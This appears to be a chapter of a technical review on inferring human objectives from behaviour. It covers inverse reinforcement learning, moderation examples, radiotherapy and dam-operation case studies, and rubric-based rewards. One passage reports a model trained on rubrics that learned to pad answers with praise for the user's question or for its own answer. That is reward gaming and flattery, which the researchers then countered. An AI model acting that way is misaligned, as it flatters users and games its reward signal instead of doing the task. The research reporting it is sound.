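The average improved by 14 points, while safety fell to roughly chance level. Because the method learned a single reward, the designers had no weight they could adjust to correct this. The method also assumes that a demonstration is always better than the model's own answer. If two demonstrators answer a disputed question in opposite ways, the reward model learns to favour both demonstrations over the model's answer, even if that answer is a compromise both demonstrators might accept.

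### Why behaviour fits many objectives

The simplest way to explain any behaviour is with a reward function that gives every action the same score, which makes every policy optimal, including the expert's. Maximum-entropy IRL largely avoids this problem because, under a constant reward, it predicts random choices, which fit a consistent expert badly. Other ambiguities remain even with unlimited data. Skalse and Abate identify exactly which ones, for three common assumptions about how behaviour follows from reward.

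Under both versions of the noisy-choice assumption, exactly two kinds of change to the reward leave behaviour the same. *Potential shaping* adds a bonus for entering a situation and takes it back on leaving. *Redistribution* moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's average reward. Neither affects the ranking of policies, so the ambiguity is harmless as long as the system works in the same environment as the expert. Under the third assumption, that the expert is always optimal, behaviour identifies the best policies but usually not the order of the rest. An expert's mistakes can therefore help to identify the reward. If an expert always picks A, the weight could lie anywhere between 0.5 and 1, but if the expert picks C a quarter of the time, the weight can be calculated exactly once β is known.

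The ambiguity becomes harmful when the environment changes. Suppose 10% of removals are overturned on appeal. One reward function deducts 1 point for every removal, and another deducts 10 points for every overturned removal. Both deduct an average of 1 point per removal, so no behaviour can distinguish between them. If a new appeals board overturns 50% of removals, the first function still deducts an average of 1 point, but the second deducts 5, and a system trained on it would remove far fewer posts. Skalse and Abate prove that after any change in how actions lead to results, however small, some reward functions that fit the old behaviour perfectly are as wrong as possible in the new environment. The same holds for a change in the *discount factor*, which sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay.

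These are worst cases over all conceivable reward functions. A designer can exclude most of the troublesome functions by fixing a short list of features. For example, if no feature records overturned removals, IRL cannot return the second function. This restriction is a protection when the list is right, but if moderators do care about overturned removals, it excludes the correct reward function.

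A wrong assumption about how people choose causes further errors. Skalse and Abate find that the noisy-choice model can still identify the best policies if, in every situation, the expert takes the best action more often than any other. It can still recover the full ranking of policies if β is wrong, but not if it has any other error. Even a slightly wrong discount factor can produce a very wrong reward function, and research in psychology suggests that people don't discount at a constant rate, although most IRL methods assume they do.

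Small errors in measuring behaviour can matter too. With β at 1, an expert who picks A over C 51 times in 100 has an estimated weight of 0.502, and one who picks A 49 times has an estimated weight of 0.498. Their behaviour is almost identical, but A ranks above C under the first estimate and below it under the second. For a nearly indifferent expert, a designer should report a range of weights instead of naming a preferred option.

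### Preferences and irrationality

The most general objection to IRL comes from Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function and a *planner*, which turns any reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's skill and bias. An observer sees only the behaviour. If there are no limits on what the planner can be, the behaviour can't rule out any reward function, because some planner would turn each one into exactly what the person did. For example, a moderator who leaves up abusive posts may value free expression and be good at promoting it, or may value harm prevention and be consistently bad at it.

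A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails, because three absurd explanations are among the simplest:

- The person has no preferences and just behaves this way.
- The person's only goal is to do, at each moment, whatever he or she in fact does, and the person succeeds perfectly.
- The person wants to avoid doing whatever he or she in fact does, and fails every time.

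Each of these explanations needs little more than a description of the behaviour. A sensible account of a person also has to describe many biases, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts the price they will pay for chocolate, and why it shifts the price of wine less. Simplicity also cannot distinguish a sensible account from one in which the person wants the opposite and chooses actions that work against what they want, because reversing both the wants and the planning adds only a few symbols.

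The first part of this argument is a short proof, but the part about simplicity is less secure. The length of a description depends on the language used, so Armstrong and Mindermann have to assume a "reasonable" language. They also support the claim that sensible accounts are complex with examples, but leave it as a conjecture. Still, a critic would have to produce a simple rule that extracts sensible preferences from behaviour alone, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that nobody has managed this despite long effort.

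### What can narrow the choice

Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of inferring preferences, since people do it every day and often agree. To do so, people must share *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. Observation alone can't supply these assumptions. One of them, built into the noisy-choice model, is that people choose better options more often than worse ones. A moderation team could add others, for example that decisions made after discussion with a colleague reveal more about what moderators want than those made at the end of a long shift.

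Such assumptions make IRL possible, but they can favour one side in a dispute about goals. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite research in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. If one group of moderators regards lenient decisions as careless and another regards them as principled, the normative assumption settles the dispute before any data are collected. Designers should therefore write the assumption down and show it to both groups.

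Another remedy is to observe the expert under varied conditions. Skalse and Abate cite work showing that evidence from several environments reduces the ambiguity of the reward. In the moderation example, a second pair of options is enough to separate the two explanations of the expert who picks A over C three times in four. That person would pick A over B 82% of the time with a weight of 0.555 and β at 1, but 68% of the time with a weight of 0.775 and β at 0.2. This works because the table fixes the scores and the weights sum to 1, so the scale of the reward is fixed. Varying the conditions doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann's objection, since a person with a consistent bias may carry it into every environment.

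A designer can also supplement demonstrations with comparisons, as Peschl and colleagues do in MORAL. A moderator who left up an abusive post by mistake may recognise the mistake when asked to compare leaving it up with removing it. But answering a question is also behaviour, so the designer must still assume that people know what they want and answer more or less sincerely.

More realistic models of human choice also help, at least in part. Skalse and Abate report that errors in the inferred reward shrink as the model of behaviour improves, but that attempts to learn such a model from data have run into significant practical difficulties.

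### An expert whom no weights fit

All the calculations so far assume that the expert adds up weighted scores. Consider a moderator who chooses among all three policies and always picks B. With a weight w on free expression, the noisy-choice model gives this choice the probability

P(B) = 1 / [1 + exp(β(10w − 4)) + exp(β(6 − 10w))].

For any β, the best weight is 0.5, which makes the two exponentials equal and their sum as small as possible. The probability is then 1/(1 + 2exp(β)), which is 15.5% at β = 1 and 29% at β = 0.2. It reaches its maximum of one third at β = 0, so the best-fitting description is a person who chooses at random.

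That description is wrong, because a random chooser would pick B ten times in a row only once in about 59,000 attempts. The moderator may be choosing the option whose worse score is highest. The worse score is 0 for A, 4 for B and 0 for C, so this rule explains every choice. The error comes from the weighted sum, which can never rank B first, and the fitting procedure can account for this failure only by adjusting β.

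A designer can test whether a low estimated β reflects a bad model or an unreliable person by asking the person the same questions twice. If the answers match, the problem is the model. Kitaoka and Eto's gap is another sign of a bad model, since for this moderator it never falls below 1, whatever the weights.

The moderator may not be following the worse-score rule, because someone who insists on at least 3 points for each objective and then maximises the total would also pick B every time. A policy that scored 3 on free expression and 9 on harm prevention would distinguish the two rules, because someone following the worse-score rule would still pick B, while someone with the 3-point minimum would switch to the new policy.

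### Demonstrators who want different things

As with pooled comparisons, a single reward function fitted to the pooled logs of people with different goals may not describe any of those goals. Imitating the pooled data does not reliably give a good compromise either. *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (2024) reports that imitating a blend of two experts' datasets often produces policies that are not Pareto-optimal.

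Fitting each person separately avoids the problem but needs a lot of data from everyone. A common compromise is to group people by inferred weights. Likmeta and colleagues' method does this using only logs, not a simulator. It first fits a model that imitates each person, then looks for weights under which no small change to the imitated behaviour would raise the return. To find each group's weights, it starts with a guess, estimates the probability that each person belongs to each group, recalculates the weights from those probabilities, and repeats the last two steps until the results settle.

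The researchers tested the method on 10 people, who drove on a simulated three-lane highway for about five and a half hours in total. The reward had three features, which penalised staying out of the right-hand lane when it was free, changing lanes, and being close to the car in front. The last feature also served as a proxy for speed, because the simulated car slowed down automatically behind other traffic. The researchers set the number of groups to four.

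| Group | Right lane left free | Lane changes | Closeness to car in front | Drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.91 | 5 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.00 | 1 |

Group 1 kept right and overtook slow vehicles, while group 2 cared mainly about speed and rarely used the right lane. Grouping the drivers by their average feature totals instead put two of the fast drivers with the three from group 1. Inferred weights can therefore separate people whose overall behaviour looks similar.

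Nobody knows the drivers' true weights, so the evidence that the groups are real is indirect. Drivers scored better on their own group's reward function than other drivers did, but the method assigns people to groups on much the same basis. The researchers also trained a policy on each reward function, but for group 2 the training didn't find a policy that did as well as the drivers. Adding groups always improves the fit, but when the researchers added more, the new groups had nearly the same weights as existing ones, which suggests there were already enough.

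The table also shows why designers shouldn't read weights directly as values. Nine of the ten drivers have a weight of zero on lane changes, but they may still dislike them. Likmeta and colleagues explain that needless lane changes already slow drivers down, so the other features explain why the drivers avoid them. The size of a weight also depends on the units. A single lane change counted as 30 penalty points, while leaving the right lane free counted as 1 point per tenth of a second.

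A second test, on 14 Twitter accounts, used a record of what each account reposted between November 2018 and January 2019. The features were the popularity of the reposted tweets, the number of recent reposts and the time since the last one. The method found one group of four accounts with a weight of 0.78 on popularity, and these turned out to be mostly commercial. But the researchers couldn't know which tweets each user had seen. They assumed a 1% chance for every tweet from a followed account, and since ignoring a tweet counts as a choice, the weights rest partly on that guess. Moderation logs would raise the same question if they left out the posts that a moderator saw and left alone. (A third test, on the operation of the Lake Como dam, looks for changes in priorities over time.)

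This grouping assumes that everyone uses the same features and differs only in the weights. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Diverse Experts*, relax the assumption by inferring a separate reward vector for each expert. Their method, MOIQ, penalises differences between these vectors to encourage what they call reward consensus. A further network estimates the weights for demonstrations that lack them. Because the experts' reward vectors become similar, the system can also serve someone whose weights match none of the experts'. Yang, Zhang and colleagues report results close to expert level when every demonstration is labelled with its weights, and competitive results when the labels are few or noisy.

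The penalty is sensible when experts agree about what each value means and their vectors differ because of limited data. When they disagree about what counts as harm, the penalty pulls their definitions towards a compromise that perhaps nobody holds. A designer should therefore compare the experts' labels for each value before using such a method.

Moderators who weigh the values differently may still share some absolute limits. Multi-Objective Constraint Inference (MOCI), a method by Shah and colleagues, is meant to separate these shared constraints from individual preferences. It groups demonstrators with maximum-entropy IRL, much as above, and gives zero probability to any trajectory that enters a forbidden situation. The candidates for forbidden situations are those that no demonstrator entered. Forbidding one removes some trajectories from Z(w), which makes the observed trajectories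 more probable. If the increase exceeds a threshold, the method adds the constraint.

In the experiments, simulated travellers crossed a grid in which water was forbidden. Ten trajectories came from a traveller who preferred grass and ten from one who preferred rocks, with no labels to tell them apart. On a five-by-five grid, MOCI's mean squared error in identifying forbidden squares was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods that assume all demonstrators want the same thing. MOCI also recovered the travellers' opposite preferences.

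Separation into groups explains little of MOCI's advantage in finding constraints. Over 50 repetitions, its average error was 0.0233 with two groups and 0.0267 with one, a small difference compared with the variation between runs. Users must choose the number of groups in advance, and the method doesn't detect constraints that people occasionally break.

MOCI also marked some ordinary squares as forbidden because no traveller had happened to visit them. The same could happen in moderation. Suppose moderators choose among all three policies and pick A three times in four, C once in four, and B never. With an expression weight of 0.555 and β at 1, the model gives B a probability of about 14%. Forbidding B raises the probability of every observed choice by 16%, which increases the log-likelihood by 0.15. That exceeds the threshold of 0.05 that Shah and colleagues used in those 50 repetitions,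 so the same rule would mark B as forbidden, although the moderators may only like it less. The designer can check an inferred constraint like this one by asking the moderators whether they would ever accept B, and under what circumstances.

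## Capturing judgement that experts cannot put into words

Asking moderators whether they would ever accept policy B helps only if they can answer. Many experienced people decide well but can't explain how. Psychologists were fitting models to such people's decisions decades before anyone used the term inverse reinforcement learning, and engineers have since done the same with records from hospitals and dams. Both lines of work are relevant to how much we can learn about an expert's knowledge from an inferred objective.

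### Knowing more than one can tell

The philosopher Michael Polanyi called such knowledge *tacit*. "We can know more than we can tell", he wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). His examples included picking out a familiar face from a thousand others, which people can do without being able to say how, and riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side, and has to turn more tightly the slower the bicycle is going. Cyclists follow this rule without knowing it, and learning the rule does not teach someone to ride.

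Polanyi also noticed that people can communicate some of this knowledge if they are given a suitable way to do so. A witness who cannot describe a face can pick out its features from a large collection of pictures of noses, mouths and so on, and the police can assemble a likeness from those choices. Comparisons of trajectories work in much the same way. The contractors who taught a simulated robot to do a backflip only had to pick which of two clips looked more like a backflip.

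Recognising good work is easier than specifying it because a judge deals with one case at a time. Suppose one football fan writes "I'm going to kill you" to another after a match. A moderator may see at once that it is a joke, from the earlier messages, the reply and the way the two usually talk. To write a rule, the moderator would have to list all such cues, say how much each counts and how they affect each other, and cover posts that nobody has written yet.

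Designers should distinguish tacit judgement from an undefined goal, although a moderator may say "I can't explain it" in both cases. A moderator with tacit judgement will still give much the same answer a week later, or when asked in different words, whereas one with no settled view may give a different answer.

### Models that outperform the experts they copy

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, asked whether a simple formula could replace the expert it imitates. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients in a group of 861, using only each patient's eleven scores on a personality questionnaire, the MMPI. Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the eleven scores to each psychologist's judgements, then compared the judgements and the weighted sums with the patients' actual diagnoses, which were based on fuller information. On average, the psychologists'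 judgements had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the weighted sums had a correlation of 0.31. The weighted sums were generally still more accurate than the psychologists when Goldberg fitted them to a small set of cases and tested them on new ones.

It may seem odd that a copy can beat the original. The explanation comes from the *lens model* of the psychologist Egon Brunswik, which, as *Determinants of linear judgment* recounts, researchers have used since the 1960s to study how people make predictions. It treats both the expert's judgement and the true outcome as functions of the same cues. If both functions are weighted sums plus a remainder, then

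expert's accuracy = M × R + C × √(1 − E²) × √(1 − R²).

Each letter stands for a correlation. M is the accuracy of the model of the expert. R is how closely the expert's judgements follow that model, and E is the accuracy of the best possible weighted sum of the cues. C is the correlation between the two remainders, and is positive if the expert tends to depart from the model in the right direction.

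If C is zero, the expert's accuracy is M × R. Since R is below 1 for any real person, the model is more accurate. It applies the expert's weights consistently, while the expert gets tired or distracted. With an M of 0.31, an E of 0.46 and, for illustration, an R of 0.8, the expert's accuracy is 0.25 when C is zero. To match the model, the expert needs a C of about 0.12, which requires some valid knowledge that no weighted sum can express. Goldberg's psychologists had such knowledge, since their departures from their models were related to what the best weighted sum missed. On average, though, it added less accuracy than their inconsistency removed.

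Robyn Dawes went further in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (1979), comparing models of experts with weighted sums that used almost no expert input. Some sums had weights that were random except for their signs, so that a higher test score always counted in a student's favour. Others gave every cue the same weight. The numbers below are correlations with the true outcome.

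| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Graduate students' grades, judged at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Graduate students' grades, judged at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

An earlier report, *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, described several situations in which random weights with the right signs beat both the judges and the models of them. A model can therefore outperform an expert, as in Goldberg's result, without having captured the expert's sense of what matters most, because almost any weights with the right signs would have done about as well. The experts seem mainly to have known which cues to look at and whether each one should raise or lower the prediction.

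Weights still matter for contested objectives. Equal weights work well in Dawes's examples because the cues mostly agree. Students with high grades tend to have high test scores too, so different weights produce similar rankings. Free expression and harm prevention conflict, so A and C tie at equal weights, and even the slightest change to the weights decides which one wins.

A model also reproduces any mistake that an expert makes consistently. *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, a review of this kind of modelling, describes a study by Hughes in which experts rated 500 ears of corn. The experts largely agreed with one another, and a model of a typical expert matched their predictions closely. But the model's predictions correlated only weakly with the actual yield, because the experts put too much weight on the length of the ear. Their agreement therefore did not prove that they were right, though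 the model made their error visible, so they could learn from it.

Judgements about corn can be checked against its yield, and judgements about patients against their diagnosis, but no measurement shows which of two moderation policies strikes the right balance. A model of a moderator can therefore improve on the moderator only by being more consistent, and only if the moderator's inconsistencies were mistakes. One way to find out is to collect the cases in which the model and the moderator disagree and show them to the moderator again. If the moderator now agrees with the model, the original decision was probably a mistake. If the moderator stands by the original decision, the model probably lacks a cue the moderator used, such as whether the two people in the exchange know each other.

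### Answers that depend on the question

All of this assumes the expert has a stable judgement for the model to capture. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic's *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971) found that people sometimes don't have one. Participants saw pairs of bets with nearly the same average payoff. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the riskier one gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Participants first chose the bet they would rather play, and later put a price on each bet separately. In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 participants gave the riskier bet a higher price in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. A common explanation is that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it enough for the odds.

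The same thing happens with public trade-offs. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988), in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, described two road safety programmes. Programme X would result in 500 casualties a year and cost $55 million, while programme Y would result in 570 and cost $12 million. When people had to choose, 67% preferred X. Other people saw the same figures with one missing, and filled it in to make the programmes equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for X.

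X costs $43 million more and prevents 70 more casualties, or about $614,000 per casualty prevented. A designer who inferred weights from people's choices would conclude that most of them value preventing a casualty at more than that, but one who used the filled-in numbers would conclude that nearly all of them value it at less. Slovic interprets this to mean that people often construct a preference while answering, and that the preference they construct depends on the question. Choosing draws attention to the attribute that seems more important, here safety, while filling in a number makes people work out an exchange rate.

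Content moderators might show the same effect. They may favour whichever value they consider more important when choosing between policies, but give a number that implies the opposite choice when asked how many harmless posts they would delete to remove one more threat. It therefore makes sense for the designer to ask both questions and compute the weights each answer implies. If the two sets of weights are close, the designer has some reason to think they describe the moderator. If they are far apart, averaging them would give a precise number for a preference that may not exist, so the moderator should see both answers and have a chance to reconcile them.

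Decisions that people make at work are less artificial than answers to such questions, because the consequences are real and the cases familiar. Framing still affects these decisions, since software determines which options people see and in what order. Researchers have tried to infer the trade-offs people make from detailed records of past decisions in radiotherapy and water management.

### Weights from finished treatment plans

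In modern radiotherapy, a treatment plan sets the intensity of many small beams. The tumour has to receive enough radiation while nearby organs receive as little as possible. Software computes the plan by minimising a weighted sum of penalties, such as one for the maximum dose to the bladder. Nobody knows the right penalties and weights in advance, so planners adjust them, look at the resulting plan, and adjust them again until the plan seems right. They can recognise a good plan without being able to write down the objective it should optimise.

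Chan, Craig and colleagues (2014), in *Generalized Inverse Multiobjective Optimization with Application to Cancer Therapy*, ran this process backwards. Let x be a possible plan, f₁(x), f₂(x) and so on its penalties, and w₁, w₂ and so on their weights. Given a finished plan p, the method looks for the weights that minimise the ratio

gap = [w₁f₁(p) + w₂f₂(p) + …] / [the lowest value of w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + … for any possible plan x].

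A gap of 1 means the finished plan is optimal under those weights. A gap of 1.1 means its weighted penalty is 10% higher than necessary. Real plans often fall short of the Pareto front. Standard inverse methods may then have no solution, but this method returns the weights that make the plan as nearly optimal as possible. Chan and colleagues used prostate cancer data from a Toronto hospital to show that a few objectives with inferred weights could generate clinically acceptable treatments.

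A simple calculation, explained by Ajayi, Lee and Schaefer (2022) in *Objective Selection for Cancer Treatment*, gives both the gap and the weights. The computer searches for a plan that reduces every penalty by the same proportion, and makes that proportion as large as possible. Suppose the best it can do is cut every penalty to at most 90% of its value in the finished plan. The smallest possible gap is then 1/0.9, or about 1.11. The weights are a by-product of the search, and measure how strongly each penalty limits further reduction. If the bladder penalty could easily fall below 90%, its weight is zero because it isn't limiting the reduction.

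The method couldn't explain the moderator who always picks B, because no weights rank B first. Radiotherapy doesn't have this problem, since planners can blend any two plans, and with the penalties Ajayi and colleagues use, a blend is never worse than the average of the two. If the network applied A to a random half of its posts and C to the rest, it would score 5 on both objectives, which beats B. If users would find that arbitrary, the network can't blend its policies and needs a method that doesn't rely on weighted sums.

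Ajayi and colleagues also wanted to find out which objectives planners use, so they listed 32 candidates. Those for the bladder, the rectum and the two hip joints were the maximum dose and various penalties for doses above a threshold. Those for the target area were the distance from the prescribed dose and the unevenness of the dose. There are 906,192 ways to pick six objectives out of 32, too many to test, so the researchers mainly used a *greedy* method. It starts with the objective that gives the smallest gap, then repeatedly adds the one that reduces the gap most until it has six. They tried this on 24 patients. They also chose objectives for a group of 18 patients at once and tested them on the other 6. The averages below come from the gaps they report for each patient.

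| Objectives and weights | Average gap, 24 patients |
|---|---|
| All 32 objectives, weights fitted to each patient | 1.14 |
| Six objectives and weights fitted to each patient | 1.15 |
| Six shared objectives, weights fitted to each patient | 1.16 |
| Shared objectives and shared weights | 1.28 |

Six objectives explain the plans nearly as well as 32, and giving each patient a separate list makes little difference. Shared weights fit much worse. The different selection method in the last row doesn't fully explain this, because that method had an average gap of 1.17 when it fitted each patient separately. Planners may plausibly look at the same few things in every patient but trade them off differently depending on anatomy. If so, the hard part to put into words is the adjustment from case to case, which a single set of weights leaves out.

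The study provides limited evidence about planners. Researchers had generated both the synthetic patients and their "historical" plans to resemble clinical ones. The plans for all six test patients were easy to explain, with gaps of 1.10 or less when all 32 objectives were available, while the hardest patient's plan had a gap of 1.30. Another plan for that patient could have cut every penalty by 23%, so the historical plan was either wasteful or served a purpose missing from the 32 objectives. Only the shared weights in the last row of the table came from the group of 18 patients alone. For the other rows, the researchers fitted each test patient's weights to that patient's own finished plan, which a new patient wouldn't have. They propose borrowing the weights from a similar earlier patient, but didn't test this.

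The study checked whether the inferred objectives reproduce the original plans by comparing how much of each organ received each level of radiation. For the bladder, plans built from the inferred objectives were closer to the originals than plans built from random objectives in 23 of 24 patients, on the simplest of three measures of distance. But random objectives are a weak baseline, and a list of objectives from an experienced planner would have been a stronger one.

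A hospital would normally have plans from several planners, who may disagree. In *Model Fitting in Generalized Inverse Linear Optimization*, Babier, Chan and colleagues study how to fit one objective to several people's solutions of the same problem, and describe the result as an implicit consensus. For one common version of the method, they prove that if all the observed solutions are feasible, fitting the objective to all of them gives the same answer as fitting it to their average. A hospital may want this for radiotherapy, but the fitted weights don't show whether the planners disagreed, because two planners with opposite priorities produce the same weights as two who both prefer the middle.

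### Sixty-five years of decisions at Lake Como

Likmeta and colleagues, whose method also sorted the highway drivers into groups, tried to infer how much weight the operator of a dam on Lake Como, in northern Italy, gives to each of two competing objectives. Every day the operator decides how much water to release. Snowmelt fills the lake between May and July, and farmers downstream, who irrigate 1,400 square kilometres, want the operator to save it for the summer. However, a full lake can flood the city of Como, which lies at the lowest point of the shore. These objectives are well known, but the operator has never had to state how much each one counts. The study tried to work this out from daily records of lake levels, inflows and releases from 1946, the dam's first year, to 2010.

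They used three penalties as features. The first measures how far the release falls short of the demand for water. The flood feature penalises small releases when the lake is high, and the drought feature penalises large releases when it is low.

As with the drivers, the method needs only the records. It builds on an idea in Pirotta and Restelli's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Policy Gradient Minimization*: if the operator's policy is the best one for some set of weights, no small change to it can raise the weighted return. The calculation has three steps.

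1. Fit a formula that imitates the operator. Here it predicts each day's release from the lake level, the previous day's inflow, the day's demand and the releases of the previous two days.
2. Estimate how the total for each feature would change if each coefficient in the formula changed slightly. The records allow this because the operator doesn't follow the formula exactly. Days on which the actual release was a little above or below the prediction serve as small natural experiments.
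3. Find the weights for which the gains and losses cancel out.

If g₁, g₂ and g₃ are the changes in the three totals when a coefficient rises slightly, the condition in the last step is

w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + w₃g₃ = 0,

with one such equation for each coefficient. Take an invented example with two objectives, in which releasing slightly more water in spring improves the flood score by 2 and worsens the supply score by 3. An operator who has found the best balance must have weights for which 2w = 3(1 − w), so the weight on floods is 0.6. With a lower weight the operator would have released less, and with a higher one more. In practice the estimates are noisy, so usually no weights satisfy all the equations. The algorithm then picks the weights that require the smallest correction to the estimates, taking into account how uncertain each one is.

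Over the whole period, the weights were 0.47 for floods, 0.34 for meeting demand and 0.19 for drought. Likmeta and colleagues compared these with a Pareto front for the lake from a 2019 study led by Matteo Giuliani, a member of their team. The historical record lay close to the front, at a point with very little flooding and large water shortages. This supports both the high weight on floods and the assumption that the operator was nearly optimal. It doesn't confirm the exact weights, and it can't test the weight on drought because the front covers only floods and supply.

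Because priorities could have changed over the 65 years, the researchers extended the method to look for changes. It computes the best weights for every possible run of consecutive years, then picks the division into periods that makes the whole record most probable. With five periods, the weights for the first two, 1946–1949 and 1950–1959, favour flood control, and the researchers interpret these as years when the operator was learning to run a new dam. From 1960 to 1988, demand had the largest weight, 0.47, against 0.33 for floods. The lake reached its highest level on record in 1987, and from 1989 to 2002 the weight on floods was 0.94. Severe droughts followed in 2003, 2005 and 2006, and from 2003 to 2010 the weights were 0.59 for drought, 0.41 for demand and zero for floods.

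The fit improved a great deal from one period to two and then more slowly, which suggested using four or five periods. The researchers chose five because that division made the most sense given the lake's history, so the agreement between the weights and historical events is weaker evidence than it looks. They also point out that the flood period starts in 1989, although one would expect it to start in 1988, right after the flood.

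They also report that the results depend significantly on the choice of features, and that extreme weights usually indicate badly designed features. This follows from the third step. If small changes in the releases had no effect on a feature, its g would be zero in every equation, and putting all the weight on it would satisfy them perfectly, whatever the operator wanted. The flood weights of 0.94 and zero are both extreme. The operator plausibly became more cautious about floods after 1987 and more worried about drought after 2003, but it is hard to believe that the operator stopped caring about floods altogether.

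Even if the weights are right, someone building an automatic controller has to decide which period to copy. The operator after 1987 may have learnt how dangerous floods are, or may have overreacted to a recent disaster. Either explanation would produce the same releases, so the records can't show which is right.

In *Integrating Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Direct Policy Search* (2024), Giuliani and Andrea Castelletti later inferred how the lake's operator balanced floods against water supply, computed the best policy for that objective, and found that it closely approximated the observed behaviour of the lake. Their purpose was mainly descriptive. They explain in *Inferring human preferences in multisector systems via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that most global water models misrepresent dams that serve several purposes, because the models rely on fixed rules that only distinguish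 between reservoirs with and without irrigation. A close match is good evidence for predicting what an operator will do, but it does not establish what a controller ought to do, because other objectives may also fit the operator's behaviour.

### Five ways to ask an expert

Records like those of Lake Como are rare, so designers usually have to collect new evidence. They can ask experts to do the task, compare results, correct a result, comment on it, or write down what a good result requires.

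| Evidence | What it can capture | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Skill that the expert can't describe, exercised under real conditions | Results better than the expert can produce, and options the expert never noticed |
| Comparisons | Quality that the expert can recognise but not produce | The reason for the choice, and whether both options are unacceptable |
| Corrections | Which part was wrong, and what would have been better | Flaws too small to bother with, or so deep that the work needs a fresh start |
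| Critiques | Reasons, exceptions and missing objectives | Cues that the expert uses without being aware of them |
| Written rubrics | Criteria that other people can inspect, dispute and reuse | Whatever nobody thought to write down, and how the criteria affect one another |

If a moderator leaves up the football fan's threat, a demonstration records that the post stayed up. A comparison might show that leaving it up is better than removing it, but not that hiding it until someone had checked would have been better still. If the system had removed the post, a correction would restore it, and a critique might add "they're friends". A rubric could turn that remark into a criterion for every later case, provided somebody can define friendship using the network's data.

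The reasons people give aren't always the real ones, even though they make critiques and rubrics look more informative than the rest. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best. Shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. They explained their choice by the quality of the stockings, and nobody mentioned the position. A designer should therefore treat a stated reason as a hypothesis and check whether it predicts the expert's other decisions.

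Rubrics have become a common source of rewards for language models, especially for tasks without a single correct answer. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to turn reference answers to medical and scientific questions into short lists of criteria, each with a level of importance. A second language model scored new answers against these lists, and the scores were used as rewards in training. On HealthBench, a test that grades answers about health against criteria written by doctors, the best version of this method scored up to 31% higher than a model trained on a single overall rating from a language model. Because HealthBench also uses rubrics, it may favour models trained on them.

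The researchers tried two ways of combining the criteria. One added up the fixed weights of the criteria that an answer met. The other gave the judging model the whole list and had it choose an overall score, which worked better. Writing the criteria down evidently helps, but fixed weights seem to miss some of how the criteria work together, much as they did for the treatment plans. However, an overall score doesn't show how much each criterion counted, which people need to know if they disagree about the weights.

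Models can also exploit what a rubric leaves out. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, trained a model with more than 10,000 rubrics. It learned to open with praise for the user's question, or to close by explaining how good its own answer was. Human readers notice such padding immediately, but no criterion had excluded it, so the researchers added a rubric against it. They also found that creativity and strict obedience to instructions interfered with each other when trained together, so they had to train in stages.

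According to another 2025 paper, *Chasing the Tail*, the main weakness of learned rewards is that they fail to tell excellent answers from very good ones. The proposed remedy is to show a language model pairs of strong answers, ask it what distinguishes them, and add the difference to the rubric. The same technique should work with human experts. Moderators who can't say what makes a decision excellent may be able to say what makes one good decision better than another, much as a witness can pick out a nose they can't describe.

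A moderation team could begin with a short rubric and collect comparisons on cases where the rubric gives nearly equal scores. Whenever a moderator clearly prefers the option with the lower score, the team asks why and proposes a new criterion. The team keeps the criterion only if adding it improves the rubric's predictions on comparisons set aside for testing. Moderators will still have some stable preferences that nobody can explain. For those, the team can add a score learned from the comparisons alone and list it separately, so that people can see how much of each decision depends on unexplained judgement.

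## Combining demonstrations with comparisons

A moderator who applies policy A shows that A is probably the best option, but not whether B or C comes second. That matters if the system can't learn A well and has to choose between the other two. Asking the moderator to compare B with C provides this information. Comparisons are limited too, because people can only compare results that already exist. If all of a system's early attempts are bad, ranking them reveals little about what a good result looks like, and a single demonstration is much more informative.

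Demonstrations also capture rules that nobody thinks to mention. *Aligning AI with Human Norms* (Peschl, 2021), the thesis behind MORAL, notes that people generally follow social norms in daily life even when they can't demonstrate a particular goal. Peschl doesn't expect IRL to do much better than its demonstrators, so the thesis uses demonstrations to learn what is generally valuable and comparisons to learn how to balance those values. Developers of language models rely more on comparisons, which *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) attributes largely to how easy comparisons are to collect at scale.

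### Every kind of feedback as a noisy choice

To use both sources at once, a designer has to express them in the same terms. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, do this by treating each piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options. Each option c stands for some behaviour with a return r(c), and the probability that the person picks it is

P(c) = exp(β r(c)) / [the sum of exp(β r(c′)) over every option c′ in the set].

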